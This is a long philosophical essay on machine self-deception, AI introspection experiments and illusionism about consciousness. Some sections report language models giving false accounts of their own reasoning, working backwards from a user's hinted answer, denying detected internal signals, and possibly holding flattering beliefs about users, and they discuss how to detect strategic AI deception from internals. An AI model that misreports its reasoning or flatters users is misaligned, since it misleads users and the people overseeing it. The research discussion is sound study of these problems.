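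The robot was then trained with a reward for each delivery. Low readings sent it to the dock, so it made fewer deliveries. Recharging never helped it make more, because the training sessions were too short for the battery to run out. Training therefore strengthened a routine that stops low readings from reaching the register but lets high ones through. In the warehouse, the sensor now reads low and the register still holds 1. A panel on the robot's side shows "charged", and the planner sends the robot for another parcel, but it stops halfway down an aisle.

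The sensor works, but the register gives a faulty signal because it no longer changes when the voltage drops. If 1 means "charged", the register also misrepresents the battery and the panel gives a false self-report. The panel may mislead a supervisor, but the robot does not deceive her in the traditional sense. The routine arose because low readings affected deliveries, and it would have arisen even if nobody had looked at the panel.

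Whether the robot deceives itself depends on the account of self-deception. It contains conflicting states without paradox, because one is in the sensor and the other in the register. But nothing in the robot intends the planner to get a false reading. The routine blocks a signal without representing the planner or what the planner will do. Intentionalists who divide the mind place an intention to deceive in one part, so on their account the robot's division is not enough for self-deception.

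The robot does better on Mele's list, if we count the register's state as a belief. The belief is false, the register still holds 1 because the routine treats high and low readings unequally, and the robot's own sensor supplies the contrary evidence. The robot fails conditions 5 and 6, since it has no conscious suspicions and has not reflected on anything. Failing them doesn't rule out self-deception, because Mele offers the conditions as sufficient, not necessary.

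The word "motive" in condition 2 is a bigger problem. Reward shaped the routine during training, but the robot may now contain nothing that works like a wish to go on delivering. If the planner stores a number for how much a delivery is worth, an engineer could check by setting it to zero. If low readings then get through again, something in the robot functions as a motive. If they stay blocked, the robot merely has a habit that reward once produced.

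### Swapping the labels

Now suppose the engineer swaps the names, so that 1 is "empty" and 0 is "charged". She changes the words on the panel to match and leaves everything else alone. We can then apply the last section's relabelling test by checking which of our verdicts change.

| Verdict | Before the swap | After, if her labels fix the content | After, if the register's role fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
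| The register ignores low voltage | True | True | True |
| The register misrepresents the battery | True | False | True |
| The robot keeps a false belief against its evidence (if the register's state is a belief) | True | False | True |
| The panel gives a false report | True | False | False |
| The routine exists because low readings ended rewarded activity | True | True | True |
| The robot runs flat | True | True | True |

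If the engineer's labels fix the content, the swap ends any self-deception, because self-deception requires a false belief and the register now means "empty", which is true. Yet the robot still runs flat, and deleting the routine would still prevent this. It is hard to believe that changing its manual could stop a machine from deceiving itself. So anyone who thinks machines can deceive themselves should hold that the content of their states comes from what the states do. The planner responds to 1 by starting another job, which succeeds only if the battery has charge, and this is a reason to say that 1 means "charged" whatever the manual calls it. But the role may not settle the content completely, since 1 might just mean "carry on", which is an instruction and cannot be false.

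The panel is different because a person reads it, so its words have their ordinary English meanings. After the swap it shows "empty", and a supervisor who sees this may fetch the robot in time.

### A model that misdescribes its arithmetic

Language models produce reports about themselves in English, so an observer has less freedom to relabel those reports than the states of a register. Researchers can compare the reports with what happens inside the model.

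Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer, while another works out its exact last digit. Together they give 95. When someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance.

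The company warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and may introduce artefacts. Researchers can also find several algorithms in one network. But the schoolbook method and the parallel paths are different processes, rather than two descriptions of the same one, because interfering with the estimate alone should have different effects depending on which the network uses.

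The model's report is therefore probably false, but it isn't self-deception. Nothing suggests that information about the parallel paths reached the part of the model that produces explanations, so nothing had to keep it out. People also often make up explanations of their own behaviour, as psychologists have known since a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. We call this confabulation unless the person has some reason to prefer the false explanation.

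Another of Anthropic's examples comes closer to self-deception. Asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claims to have calculated it, although the researchers found no trace of a calculation. If the user hints at an answer, the model sometimes works backwards from the hint to produce steps that lead to it. Anthropic calls this motivated reasoning. The hint biases the steps, but a model that never did the calculation has no contrary result to ignore. Mele distinguishes self-deception from wishful thinking partly by how much counterevidence the person has. By that standard, the model's behavior is at most wishful thinking, and it may just be an attempt to satisfy the user.

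### Planting a concept and asking about it

It is easier to tell whether a model can detect its own states if the experimenter knows what those states are. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, achieved this by planting them. The experiments, carried out at Anthropic, went as follows:

1. Record the model's activations in response to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The difference is a vector that stands for the concept of bread.
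2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the vector to the activations in one layer while the model answers.
4. Count a success only if the model says yes, identifies the concept, and notices the injection before it has mentioned the word.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. Anthropic's production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The vectors did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so they do not simply bias it towards "yes".

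Some failures look like denial. After Lindsey injected the concept of "ocean", the model replied that it detected no injected thought, and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into one of the model's replies, where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model said the word was intentional. That report was false, but because Lindsey's intervention caused the error, the model did not mislead itself about what it had intended.

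Later experiments suggest that models detect less than the successes imply. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. Among coherent answers, Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but correctly identified at most 13.9%. Llama 3.1 405B detected up to 31.7% and correctly identified at most 12.9%. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something is unusual but not what it is. That conclusion is uncertain, because at many layers injections made Qwen just as likely to say that another model had received a thought.

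Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models detect interference with their activations specifically, or only that something is odd. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but its activations were left alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B frequently classed these trials as injected thoughts too. Even when offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injected thoughts.

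Singh and colleagues add that accurate reports do not by themselves show introspection in the sense of a model representing its own states as such. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some threshold. It would often be right, but it would monitor itself no more than a smoke alarm does. When such a report is false, it may be only a faulty signal worded as an English sentence.

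### Signals that do not reach the answer

The same experiments contain something like the robot's blocking routine. Lederman and Mahowald looked at trials in which the models wrongly answered no, and estimated how strongly each layer favoured "yes" over "no". In the middle layers, the ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection. It then fell in the late layers, before the models answered. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also examined the probabilities behind the models' answers, and found signs of detection in Qwen-32B and two larger models.

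*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces part of the process in Gemma3-27B. Some features, which the paper calls gates, promote the answer "no" by default. Other features respond to the injected vector and suppress the gates, which lets the model say yes. Before its later training, the model claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. In a different model, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, the ability to tell the difference first appeared at the stage where the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

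The researchers suspected that the training that taught models to refuse certain requests had also taught them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

So a model can contain a signal that something has happened while a learned tendency keeps that signal out of its answer. This is much closer to self-deception than the mistake about arithmetic. But the robot's planner acts on the false register, whereas these experiments do not show that any part of the model uses the false "no". If the model's later behaviour followed the hidden signal instead, the "no" would be more like a stock phrase than a belief. Also, neither a habit of denying that one has thoughts nor the robot's habit of ignoring low readings has to involve a motive.

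### From algorithms to intentions

Researchers who fear that AI systems might deceive their makers want to detect deception by looking inside the systems, because a skilled deceiver could behave well whenever anyone tested it. This requires connecting two kinds of description. An *algorithmic* description covers how a system works, such as which features suppress which. An *intentional* description attributes beliefs, desires and plans to it. "The model is deceiving the user" is an intentional description, and someone with a perfect algorithmic description of the model would not automatically know whether it was true.

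The connection could be simple, with one variable for each intentional state. The direction associated with refusing is an encouraging example, since it corresponds fairly well to the model's deciding to refuse. But a belief might consist of many simpler states, or the network might store it in several overlapping forms and use different ones for different phrasings of a question. In some cases there may be no separate state. A chess program that searches through possible moves and replies can "know" that one move is better than another, but this knowledge lies in the search as a whole and not in any one part of it.

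The same difficulty arises in the robot, which has only a handful of parts. A loose wire could also leave the register stuck at 1 while the voltage fell, but nobody would then suspect the robot of self-deception. The robot is a candidate for self-deception because of how its sensor, routine and reward are related, and a detector that examined only the register could not detect that relation.

Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a work in progress, tries to connect the two levels with undemanding versions of belief and desire, called *g-beliefs* and *g-desires*. They have to meet two conditions:

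- The g-belief that *p* and the g-desire that *q* together have the function of causing behaviour that tends to bring about *q* if *p* is true.
- They can vary separately. The same g-desire with a sufficiently different g-belief, or the same g-belief with a sufficiently different g-desire, would cause different behaviour.

A state's function is what its designers meant it to do, or what made it useful in training. The test is whether a system has two states that can vary separately and together determine what it does. A thermostat passes because its reading and its target temperature together determine whether the heating comes on. A table fails, and so does an animal's warning call that always triggers the same flight.

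On Thormann's definition, a system *strategically deceives* another agent about *p* if all of these hold:

- Its behaviour causes the agent to g-believe *p*, which is false, or prevents the agent from coming to g-believe the truth.
- The system itself g-believes that *p* is false.
- The behaviour comes from its g-desire that the agent be wrong in this way, together with its g-belief that the behaviour will achieve this.

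The definition separates deceivers from systems that are merely wrong. Suppose a model has learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji. If it tells a user this, it misleads her but does not strategically deceive her, because the answer fits its own g-beliefs. The definition also excludes an opossum that plays dead as a reflex.

Thormann does not claim that today's models meet the definition. Researchers have found activation patterns that track whether statements are true, and others that appear when a model is prompted to lie. It is unclear whether models represent how their own answers will affect a user's beliefs and choose answers for that reason. Thormann proposes to look for such a representation at the end of a deceptive answer and then interfere with it. If the model becomes worse at deceiving, it was probably using the representation to choose its answers.

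The definition covers only the deception of *another* agent. If we treat the robot as both deceiver and deceived, it would need a g-belief that its battery is low and a g-desire that its planner be wrong about this. It has neither, since the low reading now only triggers the routine, much as a warning call triggers flight. At most it has a false g-belief in the register. Thormann mentions a similar possibility for language models. If a model's training rewards it for pleasing users, it might be useful for the model to g-believe that every user's idea is brilliant. Training could produce this false g-belief without any plan to deceive, as Mele's account would lead us to expect.

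### What calling a machine self-deceived predicts

Anyone with the robot's complete wiring diagram can predict when its battery will run out, and calling the robot self-deceived doesn't improve the prediction. But the term could still help someone who lacks the diagram or wants to compare machines that work differently inside.

If Allison is deceiving herself, we expect to see more than a false belief. We expect her to examine bad reports from the school more critically than good ones, and her view to become more accurate if she stops caring what the answer is. If a teacher refutes one excuse, Allison will probably find another.

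The robot does treat bad news differently from good news. Whether its error would disappear along with its motive depends on the result of the engineer's experiment with the value of a delivery. But the robot will not find a new way to ignore its sensor. If someone deletes the routine, it goes to the dock when its battery is low and, unless training resumes, keeps doing so. Calling the robot "self-deceived" therefore predicts more than saying "the register is wrong", and at least one of those predictions is false. A machine that did keep finding new ways to ignore its sensor would also do so because of its mechanism, but calling it self-deceived would help an engineer predict that repairing one routine will not be enough.

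For a language model, the corresponding experiment would vary the penalty for a true report and measure whether this changes how often the model blocks the hidden signal. Researchers have varied the incentives in the experiments with planted concepts, but only to check that models do not say yes merely as an excuse to talk about the planted concept. One prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* offered a reward for detecting an injection and a penalty for mentioning any concept. The models still detected injections at a moderate rate, with no false alarms. This counts against one motive for a false "yes", but it does not test whether a model ever has a motive for a false "no".

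## Whether consciousness could be a machine's mistake about itself

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it had added two numbers, without any apparent motive. Some philosophers think people do much the same when they describe their own experience. Someone who burns a hand or looks at a ripe banana seems to find, in the experience itself, a quality that nobody else can observe. Philosophers call such qualities *phenomenal properties* and call a state that has them phenomenally conscious. *Illusionists* hold that nothing has phenomenal properties, and that we believe in them because introspection, our way of knowing our own mental states, misrepresents what happens in our brains.

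### What illusionists deny

In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), the philosopher Keith Frankish introduces illusionism by comparing it to a response to psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought alone. If a performer seemed to have this power, scientists could accept it and revise physics, explain it by a known force such as electromagnetism, or deny it and look for the trick. Frankish recommends the third approach to phenomenal properties, which is to deny that they exist and explain why they seem to. Most physicalists instead say that these properties are real and physical, but they usually add that the properties only seem private and impossible to describe. Frankish cannot see what the "feel" of an experience could then be, other than whatever makes people believe that it has one.

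He calls a physical property that has this effect *quasi-phenomenal*. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey illustrates the idea with an object that Richard Gregory devised. From one angle it looks like a solid Penrose triangle, a shape that cannot exist in three dimensions, but from most other angles it looks like an ungainly construction. Similarly, a brain state might look unremarkable to a neuroscientist but magical to the person who has it.

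Illusionists accept that people suffer. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) gives the example of Hippocrates, who denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction but not that people had seizures. Someone in severe pain is anxious, can hardly attend to anything else and desperately wants relief. Frankish thinks pain is bad because of these reactions. He denies only that pain has a further, *irreducibly subjective* aspect that exists for the sufferer alone and that no account of what the pain does could capture.

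One of Frankish's arguments is about the causes of our beliefs. Many opponents of physicalism accept that physical processes are enough to explain everything people say about their experiences. They also think we can conceive of *zombies*, creatures physically just like us but without phenomenal properties. A zombie would insist that it had these properties as firmly as anyone else does. If people would make the same claims whether or not the claims were true, the claims are poor evidence that phenomenal properties exist. This argument does not work against physicalists who identify phenomenal properties with brain states, because on their view the properties help cause what people say. Against them, Frankish argues more generally that when something resists physical explanation and shows up from only one point of view, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion, provided that we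 could be mistaken about it.

Illusionists have to explain why a brain seems to have phenomenal properties, rather than how it produces them. Frankish calls this the *illusion problem* and leaves its solution to more detailed theories.

### The attention schema

In *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024), the neuroscientist Michael Graziano asks how people come to say that they are conscious. He imagines Bob, who looks at an apple and says that it is red. Bob can say this only because his visual system has built a model of the apple, and his networks for thought and speech draw on that model. The apple reflects a complicated spectrum of light, which the model simplifies to a colour.

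Bob then adds that he has a subjective experience of the apple. Graziano argues that this claim needs a source in the brain too. Bob's brain also has a pattern of blood flow, but Bob cannot report it, because no model of it reaches the parts of his brain that think and speak. So it isn't enough for Bob to *have* an experience. Some model in his brain must also represent him as having one. In Graziano's attention schema theory, this happens as follows:

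1. Bob's brain attends to the apple, which means that it processes signals from the apple more deeply than others.
2. His brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, the *attention schema*, because a model helps it to control what it attends to. It likewise models his arm in order to control the arm.
3. The schema leaves out neurons and signals. It represents attention as a self taking hold of the apple's colour and shape in some private, mental way.
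4. Bob's networks for thought and speech draw on the schema, and he says that he has an inner experience with no physical properties.

A robot with such a schema should make the same claim. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), a reply to commentators, Frankish quotes what Graziano imagines the robot would say about its mental hold on the apple: "It's an essence located inside me." The information in the schema only has to affect what Bob and the robot go on to think and say, and neither has to be conscious of the schema itself.

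Graziano also explains how to find out what a model in the brain represents. With his eyes shut, Bob can report the position of his arm but nothing about its muscles or blood vessels. If he loses the arm, he may still feel it. Scientists still have good reason to say that he has a model of his arm, because what he reports usually changes when the arm moves. The same test could show whether reports of experience change with attention. Graziano considers other candidates, such as the *global workspace*, a network that makes selected information available throughout the brain. He suspects that several of these theories describe different aspects of one underlying process. His account of how the claim arises could therefore be right even if attention is not exactly what the brain is modelling.

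He prefers to call consciousness a caricature rather than an illusion, because attention is real and the model of it is useful. Frankish agrees that "caricature" suits the model, but keeps "illusion" for people's judgement, based on that model, that they are in direct contact with an inner world of intrinsic qualities.

### Whether the appearance is the reality

Searle objected to Dennett, a leading illusionist, that "where consciousness is concerned the existence of the appearance is the reality". An object can look like a Penrose triangle without being one. But if it seems to Anna exactly as if she is having a conscious experience, Searle argued, then she is having one.

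Frankish replies that this depends on what "seems" means. If seeming to have a painful experience means having an experience with the same painful feel, Searle is right, but trivially so. Illusionists instead mean that Anna's introspection represents her as having such an experience, which it could do even if she had none. Frankish later put this in terms of dispositions. Being under the illusion of introspecting something means reacting as one would if one really were introspecting it, which includes being disposed to believe that it is real. A disposition to judge and report in a certain way need not have any feel.

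This reply shows that illusionism is consistent. Searle could still say that the definition leaves out the seeming he had in mind. Some realists hold that we are directly acquainted with our experiences, without any representation that could be wrong. Frankish answers that such acquaintance could not affect anything we think, remember or say, because an experience can do that only if the brain represents it. He accepts that this will not persuade people who start from different views about what the mind is.

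In *Can you believe it?*, the philosopher François Kammerer says that illusionists need to explain why Searle's objection is compelling. Kammerer is strongly inclined to believe that he has two hands, but he can easily imagine being wrong, because he might be dreaming. When it seems to him that he is having a visual experience of a friend's red dress, he finds the idea that he is wrong almost incoherent, because the illusion of having the experience already seems to be the experience. He calls the task of explaining this difference the *illusion meta-problem*.

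Graziano compares resistance to his theory with early resistance to Newton's discovery that white light is a mixture of colours. People found the discovery hard to believe because white looks simple. Kammerer thinks this comparison makes resistance to Graziano's theory seem too ordinary, because people who rejected Newton's claim could still understand what it would mean for white light to be a mixture.

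In a solution that Frankish summarises, Kammerer proposes that introspection relies on an innate theory of experience. According to this theory, an illusory experience of something affects us just as a genuine one would, although the thing is absent. An illusory experience *of a pain* would then affect us just as a genuine experience of a pain does. But anyone who is affected in that way is in pain, so the pain would have to be both present and absent. If we rely on this theory when we introspect, illusionism will seem absurd to us whether or not it is true. Kammerer's proposal would therefore weaken Searle's objection, but it would not be evidence for illusionism. A realist can say that we find the reasoning about pain compelling because it is correct.

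### What kind of illusion it would be

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. In *How rich is the illusion of consciousness?*, Kammerer calls this a *rich* illusion, because perception itself represents something false and no new information corrects it. In a *sparse* illusion, perception only leaves something out. For example, when a stage magician puts a black cloth over a woman's head in front of a dark background, the audience does not see a head and infers that she has none. Someone who knows the trick can avoid that inference, although the scene looks the same.

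Kammerer classes Graziano's theory as sparse. On this reading, the attention schema omits the physical details of attention but is not false, and people wrongly infer that attention has no such details. Such a theory has an advantage because it is easier to see why evolution would have produced a model that saves effort by leaving things out than one that represents properties that nothing has.

Kammerer nevertheless thinks that if consciousness is an illusion, it is a rich one. People who learn that the icons on a computer screen are simplifications soon stop thinking the computer contains little folders. If consciousness were a mistake like this, we should be able to correct it about as easily. But Kammerer, himself an illusionist, still finds it extremely hard to think of his own experience as physical. He also cites a survey of 3,226 people, most of them academic philosophers or graduate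 students in philosophy, in which 27.1% accepted or leaned towards anti-physicalism about the mind and only 16% judged zombies inconceivable.

The survey is weak evidence about introspection, since philosophers may reject physicalism because of arguments they have read. The philosopher Pete Mandik doubts that introspection leads many people outside philosophy departments to find their experiences mysterious. Frankish replies that people reliably do once someone introduces them to the issue and they think about it a little. The mistake may also persist for a simpler reason. We can open up a computer or pass white light through a prism, but we have no second way of introspecting. Illusionists could use this to explain why a sparse illusion is hard to correct, but it does not explain why illusionism seems incoherent as well as unlikely.

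### Who is fooled?

Anyone who thinks that a machine's states get their content from an interpreter can raise a different objection to illusionism:

1. An illusion requires a state that misrepresents something.
2. A machine's states represent something only for an interpreter, and for illusionists the brain is a machine in the relevant sense.
3. So the illusion of consciousness exists only for an interpreter, who must already have a mind.

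Searle's objection is that the seeming is itself a conscious experience. According to the argument about interpreters, even if the seeming is only a representation, we still need to explain what makes it represent anything. Defining "seeming" by dispositions to judge does not explain this, because a disposition to judge that one has an inner essence is a disposition to be in a state with that content, and we would need to explain how that state gets its content.

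Frankish denies that the audience for the illusion is a spectator inside the brain. In his view, many unintelligent subsystems react together to what introspection represents, and nothing smaller than the whole organism, or at least its central nervous system, has to be fooled. This avoids the regress of observers that troubled Searle's opponents, but it assumes that introspection represents something.

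Illusionists can hardly give up the premise that an illusion involves misrepresentation. Even if the attention schema only leaves things out, and so need not misrepresent anything, the belief that Bob infers from it must misrepresent something. An illusionist could try to do without representational content and explain only why Bob makes certain sounds. It might still be true that nothing has phenomenal properties, but there would be no illusion, because nobody would be wrong about it.

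The premise about interpreters is easier to reject, since some theories of content do not involve them. However, the theories that work best for frogs do not suit illusionism well, because they usually require that a state, or the simpler states that compose it, has had causal links with what it represents. As Kammerer notes, someone can falsely believe in a golden mountain because there are golden things and mountains. If illusionists are right, nobody has ever encountered a phenomenal property, and it's not obvious what its components would be. On Millikan's theory, there might not even be an illusion. The attention schema presumably helped our ancestors when it matched what they were attending to, which would suggest, on her theory, that it simply means "attending to the apple", and this is true.

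Frankish admits that illusionism fits badly with theories of this kind. He prefers the view that the content of a thought about phenomenal properties depends on its role, meaning its connections to other concepts, to the results of introspection and to the person's reactions. For example, the thought might combine the general idea of a simple quality that the person knows directly with an ability to recognise a certain brain state. The brain state is real but does not fit the general idea. Someone at a séance who speaks of "that kind of ectoplasm" makes the same sort of mistake.

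Kammerer thinks it is easier to see how a role could fix the content of beliefs than the content of the representations that introspection supplies. This favours sparse illusions, in which the error lies in a belief, but the stubbornness of the illusion led him to favour rich ones. An illusionist who agrees with him about the stubbornness therefore has the harder task of explaining how a role could fix the content of introspective representations.

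Graziano's robot shows what a role would have to do. Suppose an engineer edits the robot's phrases so that the state that used to produce "It's an essence located inside me" now produces "I am processing the apple more deeply than the table". This changes the report from false to true, although the robot attends to the apple exactly as before. If nothing else in the robot depended on the idea of an essence, the mistake was only in the phrase and existed only for people who read it.

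Suppose the robot also reasons with this state. When the engineer shows it a complete diagram of its attention, it objects that the diagram leaves something out. It concludes that another robot could match the diagram and lack that extra thing, and keeps concluding this even after she has corrected it many times. She could rename its outputs again, but the pattern of what it accepts and rejects would stay the same. That pattern is a reason to say that the robot mistakenly believes in something beyond its circuits, whether or not anyone interprets it. Other readings of the state might still fit, but the more the robot resists correction in the way Kammerer describes in people, the fewer will.

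Interpretivists accept the premise about interpreters, so they have to say who does the interpreting. Dennett requires only that an interpretation would work, so for him Bob can be under an illusion even if nobody ever interprets Bob's brain, and the conclusion does not follow. If an actual interpreter is necessary, the regress begins, and it can end only with a mind whose states have content without being interpreted. Even then, the argument would show only that some mind has content of its own. Refuting illusionism would take a further argument that such a mind must have phenomenal properties. Egan's view leaves illusionists with less than interpretivism does. Her theorist could explain every step from Bob's attention to his speech, but "Bob's introspection misrepresents his brain" would be only a gloss on that explanation.

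### Mistakes about machines and mistakes by machines

Illusionists usually discuss what people believe about themselves, but people can also be wrong about machines. In *Now You See It, Now You Don’t*, a position paper from an AAAI Spring Symposium, Simmons (2026) argues that theories of machine consciousness should also explain why machines can seem conscious when they are not. Simmons defines an illusion as a relation between three things: a class of observers, a kind of misperception they tend to have, and the kind of phenomenon they misperceive. So when someone calls machine consciousness an illusion, we can ask which observers are mistaken and about what.

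| Where the mistake lies | Observers | Misperception | Phenomenon |
|---|---|---|---|
| In us | People | They take a machine to be phenomenally conscious | What the machine says and does |
| In the machine | The machine | It represents itself as phenomenally conscious | Its own internal states |
| In both | People and the machine | Each makes its own mistake | The machine's behaviour and its internal states |

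A chatbot that has learned from human writing might describe its feelings only because people describe theirs. If its users believe it, they are mistaken but the chatbot is not. Graziano's robot could be mistaken about itself even if everyone who met it thought it was just a machine. If people believed the robot's reports, its mistake would help cause theirs. Simmons does not discuss this combination, but the definition allows it because it treats the two mistakes as separate relations.

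Under this definition, the argument about interpreters applies only if the mistake is the machine's. People can misperceive a chatbot even if all of its states get their content from us, because that mistake is in human minds. A machine can be mistaken about itself only if it is an observer, so its states must have content that does not depend on its users.

Simmons applies strong illusionism to machines as the view that a machine's introspection seems to be phenomenally conscious but is not. This could mean that it seems so to people or that it seems so to the machine, which are quite different claims. To find out which is true of a particular machine, an experimenter could adapt Graziano's test of the arm by changing what the machine attends to and checking whether its reports of experience change too, including when nothing in the conversation indicates what it should report. If the reports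 did not change, the machine would probably be repeating what people say.

Simmons is mainly concerned with functionalist theories that claim to identify the pattern of computation that makes a machine conscious. Such a pattern might only make people think the machine is conscious, so the theorist has to show that it does more. Simmons adds that calling something an illusion excuses the people who fall for it, and that AI companies have reasons to prefer this explanation, because discovering that machines are conscious could bring regulation and other burdens. So a company's statement that its product only seems conscious is not independent evidence.

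Illusionists will answer Simmons's challenge differently from realists. They think no pattern of computation produces phenomenal properties, in people or in machines, so they can only ask whether a machine has the kind of states that people mistake for phenomenal ones. It is not settled which states those are. In his 2016 reply, Frankish suggested very roughly that a conscious subject is a system that represents its own mental activity and uses those representations to control it. Graziano's robot might qualify. In 2024 Frankish wrote that consciousness consists in the processes that introspection monitors, not in the monitoring itself, and he treated bodily and emotional reactions to a stimulus as central. A robot that modelled its attention but had no such reactions would be wrong to think it had phenomenal properties. People might also be wrong to call it conscious, even in the illusionist's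 sense, because it would lack most of what human introspection misrepresents.

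## The argument that computation presupposes a conscious mapmaker

Graziano's robot can be wrong about itself only if its states have some content apart from what people read into them. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) denies that a computer's states ever have such content. He argues that nothing becomes conscious by computing, because computation exists only where a conscious being has already interpreted something. Searle had made a similar argument, including the regress of interpreters, and Lerchner adds an account of where interpreters get their symbols. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but he says in the paper that he does not speak for the company, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).

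### From continuous physics to a finite alphabet

The argument has five steps:

1. At the scale of chips and cells, physical processes are continuous. Voltages and chemical concentrations vary smoothly, and nature does not sort them into symbols.
2. A process is a computation only if its states count as symbols from a finite alphabet, such as 0 and 1.
3. Sorting states into an alphabet takes an agent with concepts for the symbols to stand for.
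4. An agent gets concepts only from experience.
5. So computation presupposes an agent who has experiences, and cannot be what produces experience.

Lerchner calls this agent the *mapmaker*, because "observer" suggests someone who only watches. On his account, functionalists believe that physics gives rise to computation, which gives rise to consciousness. He thinks instead that physics gives rise to consciousness, consciousness to concepts, and concepts to computation.

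He accepts that circuits have stable states. A transistor that settles at 5 volts does so for physical reasons, and he calls this *discretisation*. *Alphabetisation* is the further act of treating many slightly different physical conditions as one symbol. He thinks a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts can change the circuit without changing the computation, because the mapmaker counts both voltages as the same symbol. But the next circuit in a working computer also responds to both voltages in the same way, and on Piccinini's account this makes them one digit.

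Step 4 rests on an account of how people form concepts. To acquire the concept of red, someone has to encounter many red things and filter out their differences. Programs that sort data into clusters seem to do this without experiencing anything. Lerchner replies that such a program only finds a crowded region in a space of numbers, and that the region would be a concept of redness only if an experience of red tied its members together. This reply is plausible for red but less so for "prime number". It also assumes that having a concept requires consciousness, which a functionalist will reject if they think that using a concept in the right way is enough to have it.

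Bishop and Nasuto report that Seraphina Astra, an independent scholar, accuses Lerchner of circularity. They answer that functionalists themselves argue in a circle, since their only ground for calling a non-living system conscious is the assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Even if that complaint is fair, it doesn't show that Lerchner's argument avoids circularity.

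Lerchner also changes the definition of implementation he starts from, the simple mapping account, which requires only that the mapping exist. He redefines the abstract states as concepts in the mapmaker's nervous system, and the mapping as an association in the mapmaker's mind. Under these definitions, no machine can contain its own mapping. But redefining photosynthesis in the same way would make it depend on chemists, because the concept of photosynthesis and its association with the leaf are in their minds.

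There is also a gap before step 5. Even if computation needs a conscious mapmaker, the order in which things arose does not by itself rule out a conscious computer. The engineers who build a computer are already conscious, so it is not circular to suppose that their machine produces a second conscious mind. A circle arises only if someone explains *all* consciousness by computation, including the engineers'. Computational functionalists do explain it that way, so they have to reject the claim that computation needs a mapmaker.

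Lerchner says that the mapmaker is the whole organism, which avoids positing a homunculus that reads the brain's states. The organism's metabolism filters its surroundings into discrete states, so the organism does not choose how to divide them up. But this makes step 3 harder to defend, because a physical process can now do the sorting without anyone interpreting it. Lerchner could reply that the organism's filtering involves experience and a circuit's does not. To support that, he would need to say which physical processes involve experience, but he claims that his argument works without a theory of consciousness.

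### One voltage trace, several readings

Lerchner's main example, the *melody paradox*, involves a device that steps through a series of stable voltages. Depending on the mapping used, the series could represent Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, the same music backwards and upside down (a *retrograde inversion*), or a stream of stock prices. If someone groups the voltages more coarsely or finely, it may be noise. Lerchner concludes that nothing in the device makes any one of these readings correct. He directs the example at Piccinini's account.

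However, the readings are not equally available. The symphony opens with three Gs and an E flat. Suppose the device represents them as 3, 3, 3 and 2 volts. Anyone can read these as three prices of $3 and one of $2, which changes only the labels. The opening played backwards is E flat, G, G, G. No fixed key can produce that from the same voltages, because 3 volts would have to mean E flat the first time and G the next two times. The retrograde inversion fails for the same reason, because it also has one note followed by three repetitions of another. To get either, the reader needs a key that changes from one moment to the next, which is how Putnam paired his rock with an automaton. So the device rules out some readings even if nobody interprets it.

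Lerchner extends the argument to every kind of computer. An analogue clock is only moving metal until someone takes an angle of its hands to mean three o'clock. Computers store a neural network's activations as *floating-point numbers*, a format with a finite set of possible values, even though the network may seem to work with continuous quantities. The argument also applies to a fully analogue chip, because anyone who identifies one of its states as a "readout" or a "hidden state" has alphabetised it.

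### Simulated leaves and robots with sensors

Lerchner distinguishes simulating a process from instantiating it, which means reproducing the physical dynamics that make it up. A graphics processor can simulate photosynthesis in detail without making any glucose. He thinks a computer running a model of the brain likewise produces no experience.

Whether this comparison works depends on what one is trying to reproduce. A computer that simulates an adding machine does add. Lerchner mentions mechanical hearts, which leave out the heart's hormones and its signals to the nervous system, so patients often have subtle health problems, but these hearts do pump blood. Functionalists think that having an experience is more like adding or pumping than like making glucose. The photosynthesis example gives them no reason to change their minds, though it does show that they too need an argument for their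 view.

Lerchner also makes a causal argument. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, never because something hurts, and it would switch even if the symbol it carried meant nothing. He infers that what a computation is about has no effect on what the machine does. But a neuron also fires because the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold. If pain can still have effects in people, Lerchner needs some other reason to think that it can't in machines.

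Some researchers expect that a robot could succeed where a bare computer fails, because it has sensors and can act. Lerchner accepts that sensors and motors can connect a machine's symbols with things in the world. He calls it the *transduction fallacy* to suppose that they can also make the machine conscious. Transduction is the conversion of one kind of signal into another, and in a robot it happens before and after the program runs:

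1. A sensor turns heat, for example, into a varying voltage, and a converter that people have calibrated turns the voltage into a number.
2. The program uses that number to calculate another.
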